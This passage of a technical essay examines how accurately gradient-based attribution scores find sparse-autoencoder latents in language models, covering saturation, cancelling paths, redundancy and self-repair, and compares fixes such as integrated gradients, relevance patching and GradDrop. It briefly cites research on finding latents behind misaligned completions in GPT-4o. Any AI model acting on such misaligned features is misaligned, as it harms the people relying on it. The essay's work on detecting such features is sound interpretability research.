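Zhang and Wang describe how to apply the correction to all components at once, by computing one Hessian-vector product for a change that moves them all together and then reading off each component's part. But that part also includes the component's interactions with all the others. To get the correction for each latent in a dictionary moving alone, a researcher needs a separate product for each one, and each product takes more compute than the single forward pass that would give that latent's exact effect.

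Zhang and colleagues estimate each component's own curvature with less computation. They multiply each component's change by a random sign, +1 or −1, before computing the joint product. Over many random draws, the interactions average to zero and only the component's own curvature remains. With few draws, the interactions add noise with variance equal to the sum of the squared interaction terms divided by the number of draws. This noise could be a problem for a dictionary with thousands of active latents. Their tests covered heads and neurons, and they leave sparse features to future work.

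### How accurate the scores are for latents

The evidence is much more favourable for single latents than for heads. Zhang and Wang repeated the names experiment in GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 24,576 latents at layers 5 and 9. They compared scores and exact effects for about 2,500 latents per layer, keeping every latent whose exact effect was larger than 10⁻⁸. The correlation was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9, with mean absolute errors of 0.00005 and 0.0007. The second-order correction removed more than 80 per cent of these errors.

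This is the same model and task in which the score for L4H11 was too small by a factor of 4.4. The selection of latents can't explain the good result either. Zhang and Wang selected them by exact effect, not by score, so a latent with a large effect and a score near zero would have stayed in the comparison and lowered the correlation. The main limitation is that the test covers only one small model, two layers and a task with a single-token answer.

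Marks and colleagues made a similar comparison on 30 sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They plotted the score against the exact effect for latents and reconstruction errors at individual tokens, but didn't give a correlation. Most scores were close to the exact effect, but some were too small, most clearly for the MLP in layer 0 and the residual stream in the early layers. Integrated gradients corrected most of this underestimation, so they used that method in their main experiments.

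The problem in the early layers is consistent with the higher values of L₃ that Zhang and Wang found in layer 0 of GPT-2. Their SAE test excluded the earliest layers. A null result from the plain score is therefore less trustworthy in those layers than in the middle of the model.

Guo and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of steering in four pairs of model and SAE. It closely predicted the effect of adding a small multiple of a latent's decoder direction. When they scaled the steps to each latent's largest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the effect better than a linear probe did, but a probe is a weak baseline. The 91 to 97 per cent agreement on signs also does not show how accurate the magnitudes are. For example, a score of −1.25 has the right sign for an effect of −4.375 but is less than a third of its size.

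### Why single latents may be easier

One reason is that a single latent is usually a small part of x, and later layers respond almost linearly to small changes. Normalisation shows how this works. Before each attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length. Suppose that a latent contributes a length a along its own direction, that everything else in the vector has length b at right angles to it, and that the metric is whatever a later block reads along the latent's direction:

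m = a / √(a² + b²)

Removing the latent lowers m to zero, so the exact effect is −m. The slope with respect to a is b² / (a² + b²)^(3/2), and multiplying it by −a gives the attribution score. The ratio of the two is

attribution score / exact effect = b² / (a² + b²)

The ratio of the score to the exact effect equals the share of the vector's squared length that does not come from the latent. If the latent supplies 1 per cent of the squared length, its score is 1 per cent too small. If it supplies half, the score is half the exact effect, and if it supplies 80 per cent, the score is only a fifth. The error arises because a stronger latent also increases the divisor, and the gradient calculation holds this dilution constant while the latent shrinks to zero. Real models have many normalisation layers and other components, so the formula is only a guide. It suggests that the score is far too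 small only for the few latents with very large activations.

Measurements on other components support this. Zhang and Wang found median errors of 4 to 7 per cent for attention heads, 42 to 45 per cent for the full residual stream, and 46 per cent for the output of a whole MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The closest comparison to a latent is a neuron patched after its activation function, because its activation is also a single number that multiplies a fixed direction. The median error for these neurons was 4 to 6 per cent.

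Attribution can be much less accurate for whole layers. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on the names task in eight models. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the scores had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006). Their alternative, relevance patching, also needs only one backward pass but changes the rules for passing gradients through each type of layer. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant, which would make the score exact in the formula above. With relevance patching, the correlation rose to 0.956.

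Accuracy also varies between models of the same kind. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares layer-level attribution scores with exact effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Layers are coarse components, so we shouldn't expect scores for single latents to be as inaccurate. But a researcher who checked attribution only in GR00T N1.7 and then relied on it in π0.5 would have been badly misled, so the result for latents in GPT-2 also needs checking in each new model.

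### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation of 0.9996 rules out a score near zero for any of the latents with the largest effects, because such an error would have visibly lowered it. But a correlation depends mostly on the largest values, so it is weak evidence that the scores are accurate for latents with slightly smaller effects.

Suppose a test covers 2,500 latents. Ten have an exact effect of 1 and a score that matches it. An eleventh has an effect of 0.08 but a score of zero, and the other 2,489 have no effect and a score of zero. The correlation between scores and effects is 0.9997, even though the search missed the eleventh most important latent. That loss is minor for a researcher who wants to explain most of the behaviour, but it could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a particular concept has any influence.

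Correlation also ignores any constant factor. If every score in a layer were a quarter of the exact effect, the correlation would be 1 and the ranking within that layer would be correct. But in a search that ranks latents from several layers together, that layer's latents would rank too low. The underestimates that Marks and colleagues found in early layers could cause this problem.

Errors may also be concentrated in a few components. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. The same components were also wrong on new prompts, usually in the same direction, so averaging over more prompts does not remove the error. On a factual task in two Qwen models, they used exact measurements from earlier prompts to estimate each head's typical error and subtracted it from the head's average score. This reduced the error of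 the averages by 75 to 79 per cent. On the names task in one of the two models, the same procedure increased the error by 52 per cent, probably because the prompts used to measure a head were not typical of the rest.

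## Saturation: gradients in flat regions

A function is saturated where it is flat, meaning that a small change to the input barely changes the output. For example, if a language model gives its answer a probability of 99.8 per cent, slightly weakening the latent behind that answer barely changes the probability, although removing the latent might make another answer about as likely. The gradient is close to zero, and so is the latent's attribution score. Saturation is the extreme case of the diminishing returns that cause ordinary curvature errors.

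### A sigmoid example

Suppose that a model chooses between two answers and that one latent decides the choice. The latent's activation z equals the first answer's logit minus the second's, and the metric is the probability of the first answer. That probability is the sigmoid function of z:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The latent has an activation of 6 and the baseline is 0. The probability is 0.9975 at 6 and 0.5 at 0, so the exact effect is about −0.50. But the slope at 6 is only 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. The attribution score is therefore about −0.015, and the exact effect is 34 times as large.

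The mismatch grows as the latent pushes the model further along the curve. At an activation of 1, the score is −0.20 and the exact effect is −0.23. At 10, the score is −0.0005 but the exact effect is −0.50. Adding the quadratic term at an activation of 6 brings the estimate only to −0.059, about an eighth of the exact effect.

If the metric has a hard ceiling, the gradient score can miss a latent entirely. For example, if the metric equals the latent's activation z up to a maximum of 1, and z is 2, the slope and curvature are both zero, so the score and its correction are zero too. But removing the latent lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The plain gradient score therefore lacks sensitivity, which requires a nonzero attribution for any feature that changes the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that explain predictions by input features,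 lists sensitivity among the properties such a method may have.

Saturation makes the score too small only if removing the latent moves the function off the plateau. Suppose other latents add another 6 to the logit difference. Removing this latent then takes the difference from 12 to 6, and the probability stays above 0.99. The score and the exact effect are both small because the latents share the effect, so a better approximation would not fix this.

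Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that their method's first-order estimate is "rather poor" when the gradient comes from the plateau of a sigmoid, and they suggest integrated gradients or relevance propagation as refinements. They used the score without these refinements in both case studies.

### How the metric can create a plateau

The flat region in the sigmoid example comes entirely from expressing the behaviour as a probability. With the logit difference as the metric, the same latent in the same model has an accurate score:

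| Metric | Value at 6 | Value at 0 | Attribution score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.998 | 0.500 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| Log-probability | −0.002 | −0.693 | −0.015 | −0.691 |
| Logit difference | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Taking the logarithm does not help when the answer is near-certain, because the log-probability is also close to its maximum of zero. It helps when the answer is unlikely, since the log-probability still has a steep slope where the probability is flat.

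Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may favour attribution patching because that metric is linear in the final logits. They still used log-probability for their main results. The logit difference depends on which alternative answer the researcher chooses, and that choice may be arbitrary when several completions are plausible. They compared rankings under three metrics in Pythia-12B on the names task, and concluded that attribution patching was not sensitive to the choice of metric.

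The sigmoid example suggests why a saturated metric can leave the ranking of latents unchanged. On a single prompt with two candidate answers, the sigmoid's small slope multiplies every latent's score equally, so the scores shrink but keep their order. Researchers who read the top of the list will still find the same latents, but a fixed score threshold may exclude them all.

Averaging scores over prompts can change the order of the latents. Suppose a second latent contributes only 0.2 to the logit difference on another prompt, where nothing else favours either answer. Its score is −0.050, more than three times the −0.015 of the latent in the example, although its exact effect is only a tenth as large. An average over both prompts would rank the second latent higher. With probability as the metric, averaging therefore gives the least weight to the prompts on which the model is most confident.

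Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract one completion's scores from the other's, which partly protects against saturation because it amounts to using a difference of log-probabilities. At the first token where the two completions differ, both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, so the difference reduces to a difference of logits. After that token, the model's input differs between the completions, so the terms no longer cancel. If a harmful answer becomes almost inevitable after its first few words, the later words add little to the gradient, and any latent that acts mainly through them gets little attribution.

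### Plateaus inside the model

A better metric cannot remove a plateau inside the model. Such a plateau affects only the latents that act through it, so it can change how latents are ranked even on a single prompt.

This happens in attention. Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can read from. The dot product of the query and a key gives that key's token a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, its token's weight w is a sigmoid function of the token's score, with slope w(1 − w). The slope is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and 0.01 when w is 0.99. A head that attends almost entirely to one token is therefore on a flat part of this curve, even if a large change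 to the query or key would shift its attention to other tokens.

The activation functions of MLP neurons are also flat on one side. ReLU is exactly zero for negative inputs, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is nearly zero for strongly negative ones. This mainly affects latents that keep a neuron off. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is 1 − z, where z is the latent's activation, and z is 3. The input is then −2, so the neuron outputs 0. Removing the latent would raise both the input and the output to 1, but the latent's score through this neuron is zero because the slope at −2 is zero. Latents that switch a neuron on don't have this problem, because neither function levels off for large positive inputs.

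As the previous section showed, normalisation layers flatten the response to a latent that already dominates the activation vector. Few latents are that large, so attention and suppressed neurons are probably more common causes of flat regions.

### Saturated attention in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues found false negatives of this kind in a 2024 study of Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One experiment used the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain", and took replacement activations from a prompt about Beijing and China. For Pythia-12B, they measured the exact effect of replacing each head's query, key, value and output at each token, then compared the rankings by exact effect and by attribution score.

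Many components with large effects ranked far too low, especially queries and keys. For many of them, replacement substantially changed an attention weight, as expected from saturation. The study also identified a separate class of false negatives, in which positive and negative effects cancel.

Their repair calculates the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it. For a query, it works as follows:

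1. Combine the query from the second prompt with the keys from the original prompt.
2. Apply the softmax to obtain the new attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the metric is twice the weight on the first. The new query lowers the gap between their attention scores from 6 to 0. The plain score is −6 × 0.0025 × 2, or about −0.03. The repaired score uses the actual fall in the weight, from 0.9975 to 0.5, and gives −0.995, which is exact in this example.

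Keys are harder to correct than queries because every later token can attend to them. Recomputing all the attention weights for each key would take computation proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key rescales the weights on all the other tokens by a common factor, and using this factor reduces the growth to the square of the length. Correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

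On the Barcelona prompt, the repair removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement that Kramár and colleagues achieved. They recommend it for attention components when averaging over many prompts. Their evidence concerns only rankings, and they did not report how close the repaired scores came to the exact effects.

### Why the repair does not carry over to latents

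The repair works because a query or key feeds directly into a single softmax. But a latent in the residual stream reaches the softmax in many later heads. It can change the queries at its own token and the keys that later tokens attend to, either directly or through the layers in between. The attribution score combines all these routes in the gradient g, which the backward pass computes using the ordinary slope of every softmax. Repairing the scores of the queries and keys doesn't change g, so the latent's score stays the same.

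A researcher could apply the same idea to each link between a latent and a later head, by working out how removing the latent changes the head's queries and keys and then recomputing the softmax. Kramár and colleagues describe this method for links between attention and MLP components, and a similar repair for saturated MLP neurons. For links into queries and keys, recomputing the softmax multiplies the compute required by up to half the number of tokens, or about 50 for a prompt of 100 tokens. The method would also cover only direct links. If the latent first changes a middle layer, which then changes a head, the estimate still relies on a linear approximation for part of the path. Kramár and colleagues did not test any of these repairs on SAE latents.

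However, a latent that acts through many routes is less likely to get a score of zero. Suppose a latent's exact effect is −1.6, with −1.0 passing through a saturated head and −0.6 through nearly linear routes. Its score would be about −0.6, which is too small but still noticeable. A latent gets a score near zero only if saturation affects almost all the routes that matter. This may be one reason Zhang and Wang found such close agreement between scores and exact effects for single latents in GPT-2 Small.

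### Integrated gradients on a plateau

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the slope at points between the latent's baseline and its current value. In the sigmoid example, ten points at 0, 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 5.4 have an average slope of 0.095. Multiplying by −6 gives −0.57, compared with an exact effect of −0.50 and a plain score of −0.015. The estimate is somewhat too large because the points include the steep end of the path but not the flat end. With 100 points, the estimate is −0.505.

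The improvement requires ten gradient computations instead of one. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, average only two slopes, one on the original prompt and one on the second prompt. They cite earlier evidence that this version performs about as well when the two prompts differ only in a small, specific way.

In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at the two ends gives an estimate of −0.76, which is too large in magnitude but would not make us miss the latent. Averaging the end slopes fails when the sigmoid is flat at both ends. Suppose that patching in the latent's value from the second prompt moves the logit difference from 6 to −6, reversing the model's answer. The exact effect on the probability is −0.995. The slope is 0.0025 at both ends, so the two-point estimate is only −0.03, while using ten points along the path gives −0.994.

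Ten points can still miss a very sharp transition. If the input to the sigmoid moves from 66 to −54, the points are 12 units apart and the two nearest the steep part fall at 6 and −6. The estimate is −0.06, although the probability falls by almost 1. A researcher can check for this by increasing the number of points and seeing whether the estimate changes.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed relevance patching (RelP) to avoid the extra gradient computations. It replaces some of the slopes in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, RelP treats that factor as a constant, so the coefficient is the ratio of the neuron's output to its input.

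They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task, with the logit difference as the metric. The table gives the correlation with exact effects for four of their eight models, first for the plain score and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.195 → 0.992 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 → 0.874 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.501 → 0.948 |
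| Gemma-2-2B | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 → 0.549 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

RelP improved every correlation for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but usually made little difference for attention outputs. Its correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, so these results are only limited evidence that it would work well in much larger models.

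These gains do not show that RelP solves saturation. The available rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants, which would remove from the score any effect a latent has through queries and keys. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not apply that rule, so the softmax kept its ordinary gradient and a saturated head still gives too small a score.

RelP also handles suppressed neurons poorly. If the neuron in the earlier example uses GELU instead of ReLU, removing the latent raises its output by 0.89. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.26, because GELU slopes downwards at an input of −2. RelP's coefficient there is 0.023, which predicts a rise of 0.07. This has the right sign but is only a thirteenth of the true change.

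RelP also holds the divisor in each normalisation layer constant, which can create a false negative. Suppose a latent contributes a component of length 3 to the vector, everything else contributes a component of length 4 at right angles to it, and a later block reads only the second component. After normalisation, the block reads 4/5 = 0.8. Removing the latent raises this to 1, so the exact effect is +0.2. The plain score is +0.29, but holding the divisor constant makes the score zero, because the latent affects what the block reads only by increasing the divisor.

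Kramár and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by analysing a toy model that only normalises. Holding the divisor constant reduced the error when the original and replacement vectors had the same length, but mostly increased it when the replacement was close to the original. Removing a single latent usually changes the vector only a little, so this part of RelP is likely to help less with latents than with whole layers.

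The only test of RelP on latents used the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched for the latents behind subject-verb agreement on 300 sentences, then kept only the selected latents active on 100 new sentences and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The latents selected by RelP preserved about as much performance as those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps, and about 100 latents accounted for most of it. This supports using RelP as a substitute for integrated gradients that needs less computation. But the test only measures whether the selected latents are sufficient, and they can be sufficient even if the search missed an important latent whose effect the selected ones can reproduce.

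### Choosing a path that avoids the plateau

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) still average slopes but measure them at different points. They examined a connection between two components of GPT-2 in the names task, moving its activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. The gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. Points there add almost nothing to the average, so with only five points, much of the computation is wasted.

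EAP-GP chooses its path step by step. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output at the baseline. After five steps, it averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the average by the difference between the original activation and the baseline.

The main test was whether the highest-scoring connections reproduce the behaviour when the rest take their values from the second prompt. For names in GPT-2 Small, with 2.5 per cent of the 32,491 connections kept, the results were:

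| Method | Performance recovered (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 56.9 | 12.6 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 62.4 | 49.7 |
| EAP-GP, five steps | 80.1 | 232.5 |

The advantage varied with the model and the number of connections kept. With 1 per cent of connections kept, integrated gradients recovered 42.5 per cent and EAP-GP 41.1 per cent. The plain score recovered almost nothing, partly because many of the heads it selected had no incoming connections and the procedure deleted them. In GPT-2 XL, with 2.4 per cent kept, all three methods recovered between 81 and 83 per cent. Zhang, Dong and colleagues report results for the year task twice, with integrated gradients ahead in one set of figures and EAP-GP ahead in the other.

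Unlike integrated gradients, EAP-GP is not guaranteed to approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, because it averages the slope along a path that bends but multiplies that average by the straight-line difference. In some of the EAP-GP paper's tests, using more than five steps made the selected connections worse.

Choosing a different path also helps less for a single latent. A connection carries a vector with hundreds of coordinates, so many paths lead from one value to another. A latent that moves alone has one coordinate, its activation, so every path to the baseline passes through the same values and none can avoid the plateau. The only choice is where along the line to measure the slope.

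## Cancelling paths and effects shared among latents

The second premise of the argument from a null result is that changing the relevant latent alone changes the behaviour metric. This can be false even for a latent that matters to the behaviour. The latent may raise the metric through one path in the model and lower it through another, so that the two effects nearly cancel. Or several latents may be redundant, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

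### Effects that nearly cancel

A latent in the residual stream affects the output directly, because its contribution stays in the stream up to the last layer, and indirectly, because later layers take the stream as input. Suppose removing a latent raises the metric by 1.00 through the direct path and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers. The exact effect is then an increase of 0.10.

The direct path is almost linear, but the indirect path runs through attention and MLP layers, where gradients are less accurate. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it estimates −0.99 instead of −0.90, and the attribution score is 0.01 instead of 0.10. The 10 per cent error removes 90 per cent of the score because the indirect effect is nine times as large as the total. Nobody verifies a latent with a score of 0.01, so this error goes uncorrected. An error of the same size in the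 other direction would give a score of 0.19, which verification would correct.

Kramár and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-12B that fit this description. For each neuron, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect, which gives 10 in the example above. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. On the prompt about Barcelona, the three worst false negatives that their remedy corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. For the neuron with a ratio of 12.2, a 9 per cent error in the indirect part would be enough to bring the score to zero. The neuron with a ratio of 0 had no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low score, its indirect paths cancelled each other.

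Their remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass:

1. Choose a layer and set to zero the gradient that flows back through its output.
2. Compute every component's attribution score with this altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each layer in the model.
4. Average the absolute values of the scores for each component.

If a neuron in a ten-layer model has the effects in the example, and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 7, removing that layer leaves only the direct effect and a score of 1.00. Removing the neuron's own layer gives zero, so Kramár and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten. Removing any of the other eight layers leaves the score at 0.01. The average is (1.00 + 8 × 0.01) / 9 = 0.12, twelve times the original score. In a model with 36 layers, the average is only 0.04, because the pass without layer 7 has less weight.

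A neuron whose paths cancel exactly would also get a high score from GradDrop, so the method can add false positives. It also needs a backward pass for every layer, or about half as many if the passes share intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found that it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because paths that nearly cancel on one prompt often don't on another. They recommend the plain score for neurons when averaging this way. They did not test GradDrop on SAE latents.

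Effects can also cancel when they are averaged over prompts. A latent that raises the metric by 0.5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues saw positive and negative effects cancel frequently across prompts, so they average the absolute values of the scores. OpenAI's search for latents behind misaligned completions keeps the signs. This works for finding latents that consistently make bad completions more likely, but it would miss one that makes them more likely on some prompts and less likely on others.

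### Two latents that do the same job

Cancellation leaves the latent in the first example with an exact effect of 0.10, which a direct measurement would detect. Redundancy can reduce the exact effect to zero. Let the metric depend on two latents with activations z₁ and z₂ through the formula

y = min(1, z₁ + z₂)

and let both activations be 1. The sum is 2, so the metric is at its ceiling and both gradients are zero. Removing either latent leaves a sum of 1, and the metric doesn't move. Removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this function to show that methods which change one input at a time can fail in the same way as gradients.

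Integrated gradients give different scores depending on which latents move. If both move together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each latent gets a score of −0.5. If only z₁ moves and z₂ stays at 1, the slope is 0 along the whole path, so z₁ gets a score of 0. This is correct, because removing z₁ alone has no effect.

The table compares the methods at three pairs of activations. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for z₁ and the second is for z₂.

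| Activations | Attribution scores | Exact effects, one at a time | Effect of removing both | Integrated gradients, moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 | −0.5, −0.4 | −0.5, −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5, −0.4 |
| 1, 0.6 | 0, 0 | −0.4, 0 | −1 | −0.625, −0.375 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

When the activations are 1 and 0.6, the zero score for z₁ is an error caused by saturation, and measuring the exact effect would correct it. When both are 1, a more accurate estimate of the single-latent effect would not help, because that effect is zero. The problem is measuring latents one at a time. The near-perfect correlation reported earlier between scores and exact effects for latents in GPT-2 Small is therefore no evidence against redundancy, since the two measures will agree about a redundant latent if both miss it.

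Because Marks and colleagues move all the latents in a layer together, their integrated gradients should give some credit to redundant latents within a layer. This would not help if the two latents were in different layers and the later one did not depend on the earlier one. The later latent would then keep the metric at its ceiling while the earlier one moved.

Starting from the baseline also reveals this kind of redundancy. With both latents at zero, the slope for each is 1, and restoring either one raises the metric to its maximum. But this reversed test misses latents when the behaviour needs both of them, because restoring one alone does nothing.

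Whether z₁ matters when z₂ can produce the same effect depends on the purpose of the search. A researcher can safely ignore z₁ when trying to change the behaviour by editing one latent, but would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the concept z₁ represents.

### One concept spread over several latents

There is particular reason to expect redundancy among dictionary latents, because training can split one concept into several latents. Instead of a single latent for false statements, a dictionary might have one for false statements about geography and another for false medical claims. If latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, as Gao and colleagues expect, splitting will be more common in large dictionaries, where researchers rely most on attribution scores.

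How splitting affects a search depends on when the latents are active. If only one of the 20 is active on each prompt, that latent gets the full score on that prompt, but averaging over prompts on 20 different subjects divides its score by 20. If all 20 are active together and their effects add up, each has a twentieth of the total effect. A concept with a total effect of −2 could then appear as 20 latents with scores of −0.1, all ranked below an unrelated latent with a score of −0.3. The individual scores are accurate and sum to the right total, but a researcher has to know which latents belong together before adding them.

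The hardest case combines splitting with a ceiling. Suppose 20 latents each contribute 0.1 to a sum of 2, and the metric again cannot exceed 1. Each latent's score and exact effect are both zero, and removing latents lowers the metric only from the eleventh onward. Integrated gradients along the joint path give each latent a score of only −0.05, so all 20 may still rank too low for anyone to inspect. Ablating groups of latents can reveal the effect if a group contains enough of these 20.

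Three of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues found to control misalignment in GPT-4o have labels about sarcasm. These three may be a case of splitting, but the labels alone are not enough to establish that they represent one concept. Wang and colleagues found the latents by steering, which can work on each latent separately because it adds a direction rather than removing one. Redundancy could also explain why suppressing OpenAI's protective latents in a well-behaved model often had little effect.

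### Later layers that compensate

Redundancy can also involve components that become more important only when another component is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect and its total effect. They calculated the direct effect by converting the layer's output straight into logits, and the total effect by replacing that output with its value on other prompts and rerunning the rest of the model.

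Removing a layer should lower the predicted token's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since later layers may also depend on it. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that removal lowered the logit by less. The effect of removing a layer was also poorly correlated with its direct contribution in all but the late layers. This was because later layers changed their output in ways that offset the loss. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers, which had been lowering that token's logit, lowered it less.

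The model had trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so could lead it to develop backups. Compensation was also incomplete, since removing a layer still reduced the logit on average. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary pretraining text. They found compensation in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied from head to head, and they describe it as imperfect and noisy. They traced part of it to a small set of MLP neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

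The effect of compensation on an attribution search depends on whether the compensation already occurs in the intact model, because the gradient measures how the intact model responds to small changes. If a later component stayed inactive until a latent was removed, the gradient would not include its response, so the latent's score would be higher than its exact effect and the search would find the latent. But if the later component always offsets part of the latent's contribution, the gradient includes that offset, and the score is as low as the exact effect.

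*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides evidence that the offset is usually there from the start. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the logit margin between the right and wrong answers. They gradually moved these core neurons from their values on one statement to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the margin along the way.

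The components' contributions changed roughly linearly as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core neurons' signal. Compensation that switched on only after a large loss would have left the contributions level at first and then raised them. Lines fitted at three points predicted the contributions at points in between with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these, the contribution moved in the opposite direction to the core signal, offsetting part of it. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 3.9 after the core signal was reversed.

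On this account, compensation is a form of cancellation. If a latent contributes 1.00 directly and later components always subtract 0.90, its exact effect is 0.10, whether or not we describe those components as repairing anything. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for output directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion that opposed the core neurons may not hold for components in general. They also studied mainly one task. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight-line pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

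Some of their results also suggest redundancy between neurons. In models with two core neurons, slightly changing both at once moved the later components by more than the sum of the effects of changing each separately. When only one neuron changed, the other still carried part of the signal.

A researcher could also rank latents by direct effect to find those hidden by compensation. This takes little compute because it needs no gradients and no further passes through the model. But as Kramár and colleagues point out, it misses every component that acts only through later layers, including all those at tokens before the last one.

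### Redundancy inside an attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another source of redundancy in the softmax. Suppose a head gives attention weights of 0.5 each to two tokens with value 1, and almost no weight to a third token with value 0. Lowering the first token's attention score moves its weight to the second, so the head's output is still 1. Only lowering both scores moves the weight to the third token and changes the output.

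The gradient with respect to the attention score aⱼ of token j shows the same problem:

∂m/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sₖ is the attention weight on token k, and gₖ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. In the example, the first two tokens have equal g, so their difference is zero, and the third token has almost no weight. The sum is therefore close to zero. The gradient vanishes only because the first two tokens supply the same information. The attention is not saturated, since a weight of 0.5 is on the steepest part of the softmax curve. Recalculating the softmax exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do for saturated heads, would not help, because changing one score does leave the output the same.

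Edin and colleagues searched the most important 1 per cent of attention weights in seven models for cases that met these conditions. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. The pattern is therefore widespread, but these counts don't measure what share of a model's behaviour depends on it.

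Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. It recalculates the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, doubling the temperature raises the third weight to about 0.07, so the difference between the third token and the others contributes more to the gradient. GIM also holds the divisor in each normalisation layer constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

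GIM averaged 2.13 on a circuit-finding benchmark that measures how much of a model's performance the highest-scoring connections preserve. The best version of integrated gradients averaged 1.56, and the plain attribution score averaged 0.93. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the connections' scores, GIM did only about as well as integrated gradients.

The softmax change seems to account for little of the improvement. Edin and colleagues removed each part of GIM in turn and tested how well the remaining method identified important input words. For Gemma-2-2B on a question-answering dataset, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the softmax change, to 0.37 without the constant divisor, and to 0.09 without the halving. For some other model and dataset combinations, removing the softmax change improved the result.

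GIM also assumes that a change to any component affects all the interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and acknowledge that it may be wrong for some inputs and models. A latent that affects only one of two equivalent tokens would get too much credit. GIM could still be useful for finding candidate latents, since a researcher can then test them in groups. However, Edin and colleagues did not apply it to SAE latents.

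### Low gradients and high importance in small models

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) reports that some components with low gradients are essential. Ye trained transformers with four layers of four attention heads each to reverse or sort short lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists. For each of the 20 heads and MLP layers, Ye compared the size of its gradient with the accuracy lost by ablating it. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across ten training runs.

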